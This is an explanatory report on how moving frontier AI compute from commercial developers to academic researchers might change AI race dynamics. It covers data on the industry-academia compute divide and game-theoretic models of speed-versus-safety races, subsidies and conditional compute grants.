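# Allocating frontier compute between commercial developers and academic researchers: effects on the AI race

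## Frontier compute and who holds it

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations on decimal numbers, or in chip-hours, the number of specialised chips multiplied by the hours they run. Frontier models, the most capable of their day, take so much compute that a handful of companies build nearly all of them. Universities, where much of the field began, now mostly study smaller systems or models that companies have released. Researchers and governments have proposed moving some compute to academics, public projects or safety research. Compute is one of the main things AI companies compete for, so moving it could change how they race each other as well as who gets to do the science.

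Developers train a model by using chips to run data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and changing those numbers after each batch to make the next prediction slightly better. Running the finished model for users is called inference. More training compute has fairly reliably produced better models, a pattern usually summarized as a scaling law. A model's error on its training task falls roughly as C^(−α), where C is compute and α is small, so each further 10% cut in error requires multiplying compute by the same factor (two, for example). Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, report that the compute used to train notable systems grew about 350-million-fold in 13 years, doubling roughly every six months. Operations per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, and developers made up the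 difference by buying far more chips.

They also have to wire those chips together, because a large training run is far too big for one chip. In 2023 a US executive order set a reporting threshold for training runs at 10^26 operations. A chip of the kind then in common use does about 10^15 operations a second at its theoretical best, so it would need some 3,000 years to do that many alone. A large model also doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so engineers split the model across chips, split the data across groups of chips, and have all of them combine their results before the next step begins. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, the chips must share data continuously during training, which takes fibre-optic cabling and specialised high-bandwidth networks. Ten thousand chips scattered over a few hundred campuses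 therefore cannot do everything that the same number in one hall can.

### Why compute can be allocated when ideas cannot

Of the three technical inputs to AI (data, algorithms and compute), compute is the easiest for a government or company to allocate or withhold. People can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, which makes access hard to restrict. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Sastry and colleagues point out that a large computing cluster is detectable, because it fills a data centre and uses as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes. Compute can be measured in chips and operations per second, and whoever holds the chips can cut a user off. Only one party can use a given chip at a time, so time allocated to a university is unavailable to a company. Supply is also concentrated, since one Taiwanese firm,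 TSMC, fabricates virtually every leading AI chip.

Oversight of compute has gaps. A satellite image may show a data centre but not which jobs its chips are running. More importantly, a finished model is a file, which can be copied as easily as a paper. Control over compute therefore largely determines who can build a frontier model, but it has much less effect on who ends up with one.

### Race dynamics, and three ways to move compute

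Race dynamics are how rivalry to be first or best changes how fast developers move and how much they spend on safety. Suppose developers A and B each have a nearly finished model, which they can release now or test for three months first. If both test, they split the market and sell sound products, worth 5 to each. If both release now, they still split the market, but their products are faulty and worth only 3 to each. If one releases now while the other tests, the one that releases gets 7 and the one that tests gets 1. Whatever B does, A does better by releasing now (7 rather than 5 if B tests, 3 rather than 1 if B releases), and the same is true for B. Both therefore release now and get 3 each, though they would have got 5 each if both had tested.

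In practice, a faulty release can drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. If that damage is severe enough, testing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Compute also affects this choice because it helps determine how far ahead a developer is. If developer A has so much more compute than B that B is six months behind, A can test for three months and still release first.

Proposals to change who uses compute fall into three kinds, which differ in who gives something up:

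- *Addition* is the purchase of new compute for academics. They gain, and no company loses a chip it already has, though the new order does join the same queue at the same chipmakers.
- *Transfer* takes compute from companies and gives it to academics, for instance through a rule that cloud providers set aside 1% of their capacity. The academics gain what the companies lose.
- *Internal reassignment* changes what a company does with its own compute. Its total stays the same and academics gain nothing. Capability research (work meant to make models more capable) loses chips, and safety research or the service to customers gains them.

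### The compute divide

The compute divide is the gap between the compute available to companies and to academic researchers. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) measured it across 650 notable models, counting a model as large if its training compute was in the top quarter for its period. Academic laboratories built around 65% of the large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2022, industry-only teams built 81%. The gap was wider for self-supervised models, which learn from unlabelled data and include the language models behind chatbots. The largest from an academically led team was ProtT5-XXL, a model of protein sequences. Its makers trained it on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but with less than 1% of the compute used for industry's largest model.

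The compute gap between industry and academia is much smaller in ordinary research than in frontier training. Among 2,333 papers from the 2021 edition of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as teams without them. Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the gap to academia's shortage of money and of engineers who can run large clusters, and to technology companies' cheap access to their own data centres. They add that academics often prefer questions that need little compute, which may explain part of the gap. They also found that across 25 subfields, a 10% rise in compute-related words in abstracts was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers from purely academic teams. This correlation could also arise if companies had simply crowded into the subfields with the most commercial promise.

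That was the position up to about 2022, and the figures since then are more lopsided. For 2023, Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) gives 51 notable models from industry and 15 from academia. For 2025, Stanford HAI counted 95: 87 from industry, five from industry and academia together, two from other bodies and one from academia alone. The comparison is rough because the counts include notable models of all sizes and rest on a list that its curators compile by hand and keep revising. Stanford HAI's web edition already credits the United States with 59 models for 2025, compared with 50 in the printed report. Revisions may add a few academic models, but it would take a great many to change the overall pattern.

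Control of the leading hardware has also shifted from government to industry. In 2019 the world's leading AI supercomputer was Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge with 27,648 chips. By March 2025 it was Colossus, owned by the company xAI, with 200,000 chips and over 50 times Summit's performance. Its hardware cost about $7 billion. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, assembled data on some 500 such systems and found that industry's share of their total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20%. Their data cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity. Google says little about the clusters it builds from its own chips, so industry's true share is, if anything, probably higher.

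Public computing power also grew in those years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI and whose staff helped build that dataset, estimates that total public-sector computing power grew 1.8-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for the private sector. At 1.8-fold a year, capacity multiplies about 34-fold in six years. Academics and government scientists have far more compute than they used to, but they have fallen behind because the ratio of private to public capacity grows by about half every year.

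Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Most of the rest belongs to Chinese firms, smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects outside the United States, and businesses that buy their own chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* includes national laboratories only in an "other" category and doesn't list universities separately.

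Chip ownership does not show how much compute each frontier developer uses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies. Google and Meta own very large fleets of chips, but their frontier laboratories share them with advertising systems, recommendation feeds and, in Google's case, outside customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore gives separate estimates of what frontier developers use. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, or multiples of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

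| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (median, H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. Stanford HAI puts the world stock at 17.1 million, though some of those chips were probably not yet in operation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively puts the five developers' combined share at probably under half. The share is rising, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic. If those two together held 20% and grew a third faster than the world total, they would hold about 80% within five years.

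Most of the chips OpenAI uses belong to other companies, so a government that wanted to take compute from AI developers would have to act on the cloud providers. A provider that had to give up 1% of its capacity could choose which customers lost access. It might well take the chips from a recommendation feed or a retailer and leave the frontier developers' contracts alone. The transfer would then give academics more compute without reducing what the frontier developers have.

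Developers can affect the race more directly by reassigning compute internally, because they have a lot of it to reassign. According to Epoch AI, reported figures indicate that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for serving users. Half of OpenAI's fleet is around 870,000 H100-equivalents, more than SpaceXAI used in total.

Universities own far fewer chips than commercial developers. Harvard announced a purchase of 384 H100s in 2023, and in 2024 the University of Texas at Austin announced one of 600 and Princeton one of 300. Stanford HAI ranked all three among the best-equipped academic institutions in the world because of these orders. In the same week as Princeton's announcement, Meta said it would buy 350,000. The three university orders total 1,284 chips, and OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 was more than 1,300 times as large. A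 typical academic with access to any chips had between one and eight. Universities have surely bought more since 2024, and some researchers can apply for time on public machines, but the ownership data contain no evidence that the gap has closed.

It is less clear how many academics feel the gap. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of US AI researchers from the spring and summer of 2022, with more than 500 replies, about two thirds from academia. Ninety per cent of respondents rated specialised talent as very or extremely important to their most significant project, and 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half said they would first hire people and about a fifth said they would first buy compute. Academics and industry researchers reported similar chip-hours on their most demanding projects, but academics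 were more likely to say that their needs had outgrown their access. Respondents who already used the most compute worried most about running short.

The survey is decent evidence against the idea that a lack of compute holds back AI research in general, but weaker evidence about research at the frontier. It counted an hour on an old chip the same as an hour on a new one, and people who never considered a large project had no reason to report giving one up. It also predates ChatGPT and most of the rush into large language models.

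Access to compute is also unequal within academia. Gelles and colleagues summarise Ahmed and Wahed's *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) as arguing that elite universities had been crowding less prestigious ones out of the top AI venues since 2012, partly through better access to compute. New compute for academia could easily go to the universities that already have the most.

### Two reasons for moving compute

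Some people want to reallocate compute to widen participation. They argue that academics pursue questions that don't lead to products, train the next generation of researchers, and can check companies' claims about their own models. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend national computing infrastructure on these grounds, with priority for work on interpretability, safety and security that industry is likely to neglect. Others want to ease the race by slowing capability growth or giving developers more room to test. Sastry and colleagues list redistributing AI development and changing its overall pace as separate uses of compute policy.

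Widening academic participation is separate from changing developers' incentives to race. If a government bought 10,000 H100-equivalents for universities, the purchase would be nearly eight times the Harvard, Austin and Princeton orders combined, and many more academics could run experiments that very few can run today. But it would equal only about 0.6% of OpenAI's estimated fleet and take nothing from any developer, so A and B in the example above would still face the same payoffs.

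The race might also slow noticeably without academics gaining any compute, for example if every frontier developer moved a third of its research compute from capability work to safety work. And some sponsors of public computing want a more intense race. Besiroglu and colleagues note that the American and British programmes for researchers aim partly at national competitiveness.

A large transfer of compute could in principle serve both purposes, since academics would gain compute and developers would lose it. The effect on the race depends heavily on which developers lose it. If developers A and B each give up the same fraction of their compute, both slow down and their order probably stays the same. If A is ahead and only A gives up compute, B catches up and A loses the six-month lead that had given it time to test.

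## How compute prices and subsidies change a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a model that much of the later work on the trade-off between speed and safety follows. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise it ends in a disaster that affects everyone.

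Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The size of μ determines how much a team can gain by skimping on precautions. Full precautions lower a team's score by one point. If μ is 10, the gap between two teams is usually more than one point, so skimping seldom changes who wins. If μ is 0.5, a weak team that skimps can easily beat a strong one that doesn't.

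Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's, which they thought was close to the real state of AI research in 2013. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s·e more to it than a rival's win. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(e·n). If that value is more than 1, the teams choose full safety. If it is less than 1, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level.

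Teams that know more behave differently. One that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is. When everyone knows everyone's capability, what matters is the gap Δ between the top two. The leader sets its safety at Δ/e (up to a maximum of 1), the level at which the runner-up has nothing to gain by cutting corners to overtake it. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster. For μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these overall chances of disaster:

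| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous in all three cases, but a bigger field can be safer when teams know only their own capability and μ is large. At μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from about 2% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak. A university that received frontier compute would count as an extra team only if the compute made it a serious contender, because all teams in this model draw their capability from the same range, and a university project would start far behind.

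The finding that knowledge is dangerous depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) drop this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, two states compete, and the one with the lower score can win by luck. Luck matters less as the parameter m, which they call decisiveness, increases. A state that leads by 0.1 in score wins 62% of the time at m = 5 and over 99% at m = 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety greatly increases the chance of winning. Public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when m is high, above about 6 in the case they plot. Below that, public knowledge is safer because the benefit of showing a distant laggard that it has little chance outweighs the harm of showing close rivals how close they are.

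Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the harm from secrecy, not as a test. In 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness (m) to be low while a field is new and high once a technology is a refinement of an existing one. Frontier training is probably closer to refinement now, since scaling laws let developers predict roughly how much more compute will improve a model, but this is an inference and nobody has measured m for AI.

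### Letting developers buy compute

Compute appears in neither model, because each competitor simply has the capability it starts with. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy it. Each developer pays a price r per unit and divides its purchase between performance (Xp) and safety (Xs). These produce a performance level p and a safety level s:

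p = B·Xp^β

s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ)

B and A are the developer's productivity at each kind of work. The exponents β and α give the returns to compute. At 0.5, a developer needs four times the compute to double its output. The exponent θ describes how much harder it gets to make a system safe as the system becomes more capable. A high θ means a large safety tax, which is the extra cost, or lost performance, of making a system safe. A low or negative θ fits products that sell only if they are safe. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars.

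The safety level s is expressed as odds, so s = 3 means odds of three to one against the developer causing a disaster, or a 75% chance that it doesn't. Its chance of winning, q, is its share of everyone's performance added together: a developer with performance 4 against a rival's 1 wins 80% of the time. In the basic version any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins. The chance σ that none of them does is therefore the product of their separate chances, so two developers at 75% have a joint chance of only 56%. Each developer tries to maximize

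u = σ·q − (1 − σ)·d − r·(Xs + Xp)

which is the expected value of a prize worth 1, minus the expected cost of a disaster (d if it happens), minus the bill for compute. A developer that spends on performance takes winning chances from its rivals. One that spends on safety pays the whole bill, and its rivals share the benefit. Jensen and colleagues also solve a version in which only the winner can cause a disaster.

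If compute becomes more expensive for two identical developers, both buy less. Each then does less safety work but also builds a less capable system, which needs less safety work if θ is positive. Safety rises overall if the second effect is larger. If a developer multiplies both uses of compute by c, its safety level changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ), where α is the direct benefit of extra safety compute and θβ is the harm done by extra performance. Safety therefore falls as compute grows if θ exceeds α/β, and in that case a higher compute price raises safety.

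If α = β = 0.5, giving a developer four times the compute for both uses doubles its performance. The extra safety compute alone would double s, but doubled performance divides s by 2^θ. The net effect is to multiply s by 2/2.83, or about 0.71, when θ = 1.5, and by 2/1.41, or about 1.41, when θ = 0.5. If both developers start at s = 3 and both get the extra compute, their joint chance of avoiding disaster falls from 56% to 46% when θ = 1.5 and rises to 65% when θ = 0.5.

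This arithmetic assumes a fixed split between safety and performance, but in the full model developers choose a new split whenever the price changes. Jensen and colleagues find that the same threshold still applies. With identical developers, a higher price makes disaster less likely if θ exceeds α/β and more likely if it doesn't.

So taxing or subsidizing compute in general could make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on θ, which Jensen and colleagues do not estimate for frontier models. They cite a finding by researchers at Anthropic that helpful and harmless language models scale similarly with size, which is at best a hint that θ is not very high. Compute keeps getting cheaper even without subsidies, and if θ is above the threshold, this alone is making the race more dangerous.

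### Subsidising one developer

A government or cloud provider could also lower the price for only one developer. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough discount can make disaster as unlikely as one wants. The subsidised developer's rivals become practically unable to compete, so it no longer needs to put its effort into performance and can spend cheap compute on safety. But unless θ is low, safety first falls as one developer's price drops and recovers only once that developer is far ahead. The half-price subsidy they use in most of their examples is far too small to guarantee safety.

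When subsidies are moderate, it matters a good deal which developer gets them. The table shows which of the two is safer to subsidize, though in some cases subsidizing neither is safer still.

| How the developers differ | Any developer can cause a disaster | Only the winner can |
|---|---|---|
| One is more productive at raising performance | The weaker one at low θ, the stronger one at high θ | The stronger one if θ is above −1 |
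| One believes that safety is harder to achieve | No general rule | The more cautious one, if their beliefs are far enough apart |
| One would lose more in a disaster | The less cautious one at low θ; at higher θ it depends on the other parameters | Much the same, with some exceptions near θ = 0 |

When θ is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety as long as neither falls too far behind. Cheap compute for the stronger developer widens the gap and pushes the weaker one to spend less on safety. When θ is high, neither wants to spend much on safety. A larger lead then relieves some of the pressure on the stronger developer, while subsidising the weaker one narrows the gap and gives both more reason to skimp on safety. Jensen and colleagues think high θ is probably the more realistic case. At the highest values of θ they plot, subsidising neither developer is the safest option.

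It can be safer to subsidise the less safety-conscious of two developers, though most people would expect the opposite. Jensen and colleagues define a safety-conscious developer as one that believes A is low, meaning that each unit of safety takes a lot of compute. In their example, the true value of A is 10. One developer knows this and the other thinks A is higher. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the second developer's error is very large, subsidising the first is always safer, because the second will use its compute as if safety took almost no compute. If the error is modest, subsidising the second can be safer.

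Under the paper's other definition, a safety-conscious developer is one that would lose more in a disaster (it has a higher d). The intuition then fails in a wide range of cases. If the cautious developer gets cheap compute, its less cautious rival responds by taking less care over safety, and the cautious one may not be able to compensate. If the less cautious developer gets it, it has a lead and less need to hurry, and the cautious one won't sacrifice much safety to catch up. This reasoning applies to developers that want to win and that value safety because a disaster would lose them the prize or worse. The paper notes that it would not apply to an organisation that cared only about safety.

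### A university project with cheap compute

Suppose a university project has performance 1 against a leading developer's 4, and cheap compute lets the project double its performance to 2. With β = 0.5, this doubling takes four times as much compute. The leader's chance of winning drops from 80% to 67%. Under the formula for winning, a 1% rise in a developer's performance adds about q(1 − q) percentage points to its chance of winning, q. The gain is 0.16 points when q is 80% and 0.22 points when it is 67%, so all else equal, extra performance is now worth nearly 40% more to the leader.

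If θ is high, the results for unequal developers suggest that this subsidy makes the race more dangerous than the same subsidy to the leader would. This assumes that the university is the less productive developer, which is an inference, but a fairly natural one because academia is short of engineers.

The frontier also has more than two competitors. Suppose the five leading developers are equally productive, spend the same fraction of their compute on performance and have β = 0.5. Epoch AI's median estimates of their compute at the end of 2025 would then give OpenAI about a 24.2% chance of winning. A sixth team with 10,000 H100-equivalents (a very large academic cluster) would win about 1.8% of the time and reduce OpenAI's chance to 23.8%. The value to OpenAI of a further 1% of performance would fall very slightly, because q(1 − q) shrinks as q falls further below one half. The real parameters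 are unknown, but they would have to be quite extreme for an entrant of that size to matter much to the leaders.

Jensen and colleagues model price changes but not transfers of compute between developers, so any conclusion about a transfer is an inference from their equations. If the leader uses 16 units of compute for performance and the university project uses 1, with β = 0.5 and B = 1, their performances are again 4 and 1. If a government buys the project three more units, the leader's chance of winning is 67%. If the government instead transfers three units from the leader to the project, the leader's performance drops to about 3.6 and its chance of winning is 64%. The transfer changes the odds only slightly more than the purchase because the leader's last few units added little to its performance.

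Whether the leader cuts performance or safety compute matters more. If it cuts performance compute and keeps its safety compute, its odds against causing a disaster improve by about 17% at θ = 1.5. If it instead starts with six units of safety compute and takes all three units of the cut from them, its odds get about 29% worse at α = 0.5. A leader whose rival has just doubled its performance has some reason to cut safety compute, so a transfer without conditions on safety spending could increase the risk of disaster.

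A university project may not be a competitor. If it publishes papers and has no product to sell, it doesn't reduce anyone's chance of winning, and the argument about narrowing the gap doesn't apply. It would mainly affect the race through what other developers learn from it. Published safety methods would raise A for everyone, and published ways to get more performance out of each chip would raise B.

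### Weak points of the model

Jensen and colleagues checked their four main claims numerically rather than proving them. For each claim, they chose a finite set of parameter values and solved for the equilibrium at each one by letting the developers respond to each other's choices until the choices stopped changing. They accepted the claim if it held at every point. They call the results robust observations, not strict mathematical results, which seems fair. The factor c^(α − θβ) is exact algebra, but they checked the subsidy results only at the chosen parameter values. They also restrict the analysis to two developers.

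In the model, nobody can enter or leave the race. This is probably its most serious gap for this question, because cheap compute for universities would matter mainly by letting in a team that couldn't otherwise take part. The most promising result, that a huge subsidy to one developer makes everyone safer, also depends on rivals becoming too weak to compete. In reality, some of them would quit, merge or ask their own governments for help.

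The model also assumes that the prize has a fixed value, so performance affects who wins it but not how much it is worth. In practice, a better AI system usually earns more money whoever else is in the market. If developers value capability for its own sake, even one with no serious rival will keep putting compute into performance. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the result about very large subsidies would not strictly hold in that case.

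In the model, compute is the only input, and developers can buy any amount at the going price. A university with cheap chips but too few engineers would gain less performance than the formula implies. A large public order could also raise the price of chips for everyone else while supply is short. The higher price might make the race between companies a little safer if θ is high and more dangerous if θ is low, based on the price result for identical developers.

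### More developers, or the same compute in more hands

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of developers affects a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most human intellectual work. Firms in the model divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, which resembles a transfer, the industry devotes more of it to speed, and an AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market is above or below a certain size. Above that size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. The paper also finds that "cautious public entry" can improve welfare in some environments, so the new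 entrant's motives matter as well as the number of competitors.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each new developer brings its own full stock of compute, which is closer to adding compute. Developers choose how much of their compute goes into capability research, while the safety share stays at 5%. With two developers, each puts 11% into capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three, the figures are 50% and 75%, and with four they are 95% (the most the model allows) and 81%. Gan fixed the three-developer figures in advance, taking the 75% from a published scenario and setting the strength of the contest so that three developers would choose 50%. The levels are therefore not evidence about the real world, though the direction of change is informative.

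Whether adding a developer leads the others to speed up or slow down depends partly on how risk adds up. In those figures, the total risk at a given research share does not depend on the number of developers, so each developer is responsible for less of it as the field grows. Gan also tries a version in which each developer adds a fixed amount of risk. Competitive pressure is then strongest with three developers, and adding a fourth can lead each of them to slow down. Total risk still rises with each added developer, up to five, the most Gan tried.

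Publication could change this if every developer published its capability findings at once. None could then get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. A university's publications would not have that effect if the companies kept their own results private.

### Which laggard, and how far behind

In the high-θ case, Jensen and colleagues treat a narrower gap as dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that the danger depends on how far behind the laggard starts. In its model, two states gain technical knowledge over time, partly by luck. In each period, a state decides whether to use a risky technology now or wait until it understands the technology better. A laggard with almost no chance of winning tends to give up. One that is close behind may gamble, because cutting corners is its only way to win. If the states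 are bitter rivals, the risk of disaster can therefore fall when such a laggard catches up. If they are only moderately hostile, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous.

A university project is unlikely to be a bitter rival of a company in the same country and would start far behind it, so it belongs among the laggards that give up or stay careful. The result is more worrying for a subsidy to a company in third or fourth place, because the subsidy could lead a company that had no hope of winning to take desperate risks to catch up.

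Stafford and colleagues also find that better safety methods can raise total risk, because a developer that considers a technology safer may deploy a more powerful version or deploy sooner. This effect, which they call risk compensation, disappears once the technology is safe enough, and that threshold is lower when rivals are more hostile. Safety research at a university could therefore help less than its direct effect suggests, at least while the methods are weak.

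People playing a simplified race behave somewhat as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful, but they found no difference between 60% and 90%. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

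Opponents' behaviour mattered more. In an analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had just played unsafe. The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was no longer significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. The pattern did not hold among players who had just played unsafe themselves. The researchers had not planned these analyses, so the results are more a reason to run another experiment than firm evidence about laggards.

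A higher risk of disaster did not deter people, and theory offers a similar result for shared disasters. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which developers race as if there were no risk, however large the catastrophe would be. A developer that waits suffers just as much if its rival causes the disaster, so the size of the loss does not affect its choice. In such a race, warnings about the size of the danger would have no effect, and a policy to slow developers would have to change what they gain by being first.

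### Compute with conditions attached

A leader or a government could also offer a laggard resources to stay out of the most dangerous part of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) explains why a simple payment tends to fail. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop once the laggard is too far behind to threaten it, and a laggard that foresees this won't agree. If the leader pays all at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Sharing technology works better because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the deal. Their example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to build them and get help with civilian nuclear power.

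By the same reasoning, a one-off gift of chips looks like a particularly bad bargain, since the laggard needs chips to race. Access to compute over a network is closer to payment in instalments, because whoever controls the machines can cut it off at any time. Stafford and Trager's objection to payments applies where nobody can enforce a contract. Within one country, a government can enforce one, so it could offer a developer or a university compute on condition that the recipient follows safety rules.

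*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards of roughly this kind with penalties. In its model, developers choose between safe work at speed 1 and unsafe work at a higher speed s, which risks a disaster with probability p_r. Suppose the final prize is large and unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast. Developers then choose safety without incentives when p_r is above about 78%. Below about 33%, they choose unsafe work, and its speed makes it better for society too. Between those values, they still choose unsafe work, although society would be better off with safe development.

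In that middle range, slowing down unsafe developers and speeding up safe ones can both help. If regulators overestimate a risk that is actually below 33%, penalties hold back useful work, but rewards for safe developers do not. This favours a compute grant with safety conditions over a general restriction when nobody knows how dangerous the technology is. However, the model assumes that competitors hand out the rewards and penalties themselves, losing some of their own speed, and that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If everyone would suffer, as in the other models, a reckless developer would do much more damage, and the low-risk range in which speed is harmless would be smaller.

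## What academics would do with frontier compute

Universities have no shareholders and few products, but academics with frontier compute might still race, because they compete for citations, grants, jobs and credit for being first. How they would use a large allocation depends on how universities and funders reward them, and the effect of their work on the AI race depends on who uses the results.

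### What a large training run is worth to an academic

Anderljung and Carlier (2021) suggest in *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* that compute funds, which are public schemes that give academics or other chosen groups preferential access to compute, would probably not be enough to make academics competitive in high-compute research. Academics have an incentive to maximise citations, and a high-compute project may bring fewer citations for its cost than hiring postdocs. Technology companies have other reasons to pay for large runs, since they can build the results into products and impressive research helps them recruit.

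A $1 million grant would pay ten postdocs for a year at $100,000 each. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, it would rent 500 H100s for about six weeks. If those chips ran at 40% of their theoretical maximum speed, they would do about 7 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of the 2023 US reporting threshold. To be a better use of the grant, the run would have to lead to more citations than everything the ten postdocs wrote that year, and the university would still need people to carry it out.

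Anderljung and Carlier raise this as a research question and give no citation data. It is consistent with the 2022 survey in which about half of US AI researchers said they would spend extra money on people first. But large language models have become far more prominent since 2021, so a successful large training run may now earn an academic more recognition than it would have then.

The argument also applies mainly to cash. A researcher who receives compute can't turn it into salaries, and will probably use it as long as the results are worth the staff time. Anderljung and Carlier mention two reasons to give compute directly. A government can buy it more cheaply in bulk, and academics may be using too little of it because of administrative obstacles at their universities or because funders would rather pay for graduate students than spend millions of dollars on compute. A free allocation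 would get around those obstacles. But it might not produce frontier models, because researchers could split the compute among hundreds of modest experiments, each with its own paper.

### Freedom to choose the question

Academics also differ from company researchers in who decides what they work on. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) presents an economic model of this difference. In the model, an idea has to pass through several stages before it becomes a product. At each stage, a scientist can follow a practical strategy, which may move the idea to the next stage, or an alternative one, which won't but may be more interesting or prestigious. The scientist chooses the strategy in a university, while the owner chooses it in a firm. Scientists value this choice, so they want higher pay to give it up.

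Suppose one scientist works at each stage and would accept a wage w for work of his own choosing. He prefers the practical strategy with probability α, and wants an extra z for doing the kind of work he likes less. If the practical strategy succeeds with probability p and success is worth V, the expected surplus is

university: α·p·V − w

firm: p·V − w − (1 − α)·z

The firm gets more useful work but pays a higher wage. It does better than the university whenever p·V is greater than z, which is more likely near the end of the process, when success is worth the most. For example, if w is $100,000, α is one half and z is $300,000, the firm pays $250,000. A stage with an expected value of $250,000 then yields a surplus of $25,000 in a university and nothing in a firm. A stage with an expected value of $5 million yields $2.4 million in a university and $4.75 million in a firm.

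Training a frontier model is much closer to the expensive end, because a developer can start selling the result within months. By this reasoning, a university would be a weak competitor even with the same machine as a company, since some of its scientists would use it for something else. The economic model also counts only wages as a cost. Compute is a very large cost in frontier training, so a university's cheaper scientists save a smaller part of the bill. Academia has more of an advantage in early work that needs many people and few chips.

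Aghion and colleagues also show that a firm may ignore a promising basic project when it has a more applied one available. The basic project can lose money at a firm's wages even if it would be the better investment at a university's wages. Firms could neglect safety questions with no near-term product for the same reason, although a company that expects to need the answers has an incentive to fund the research.

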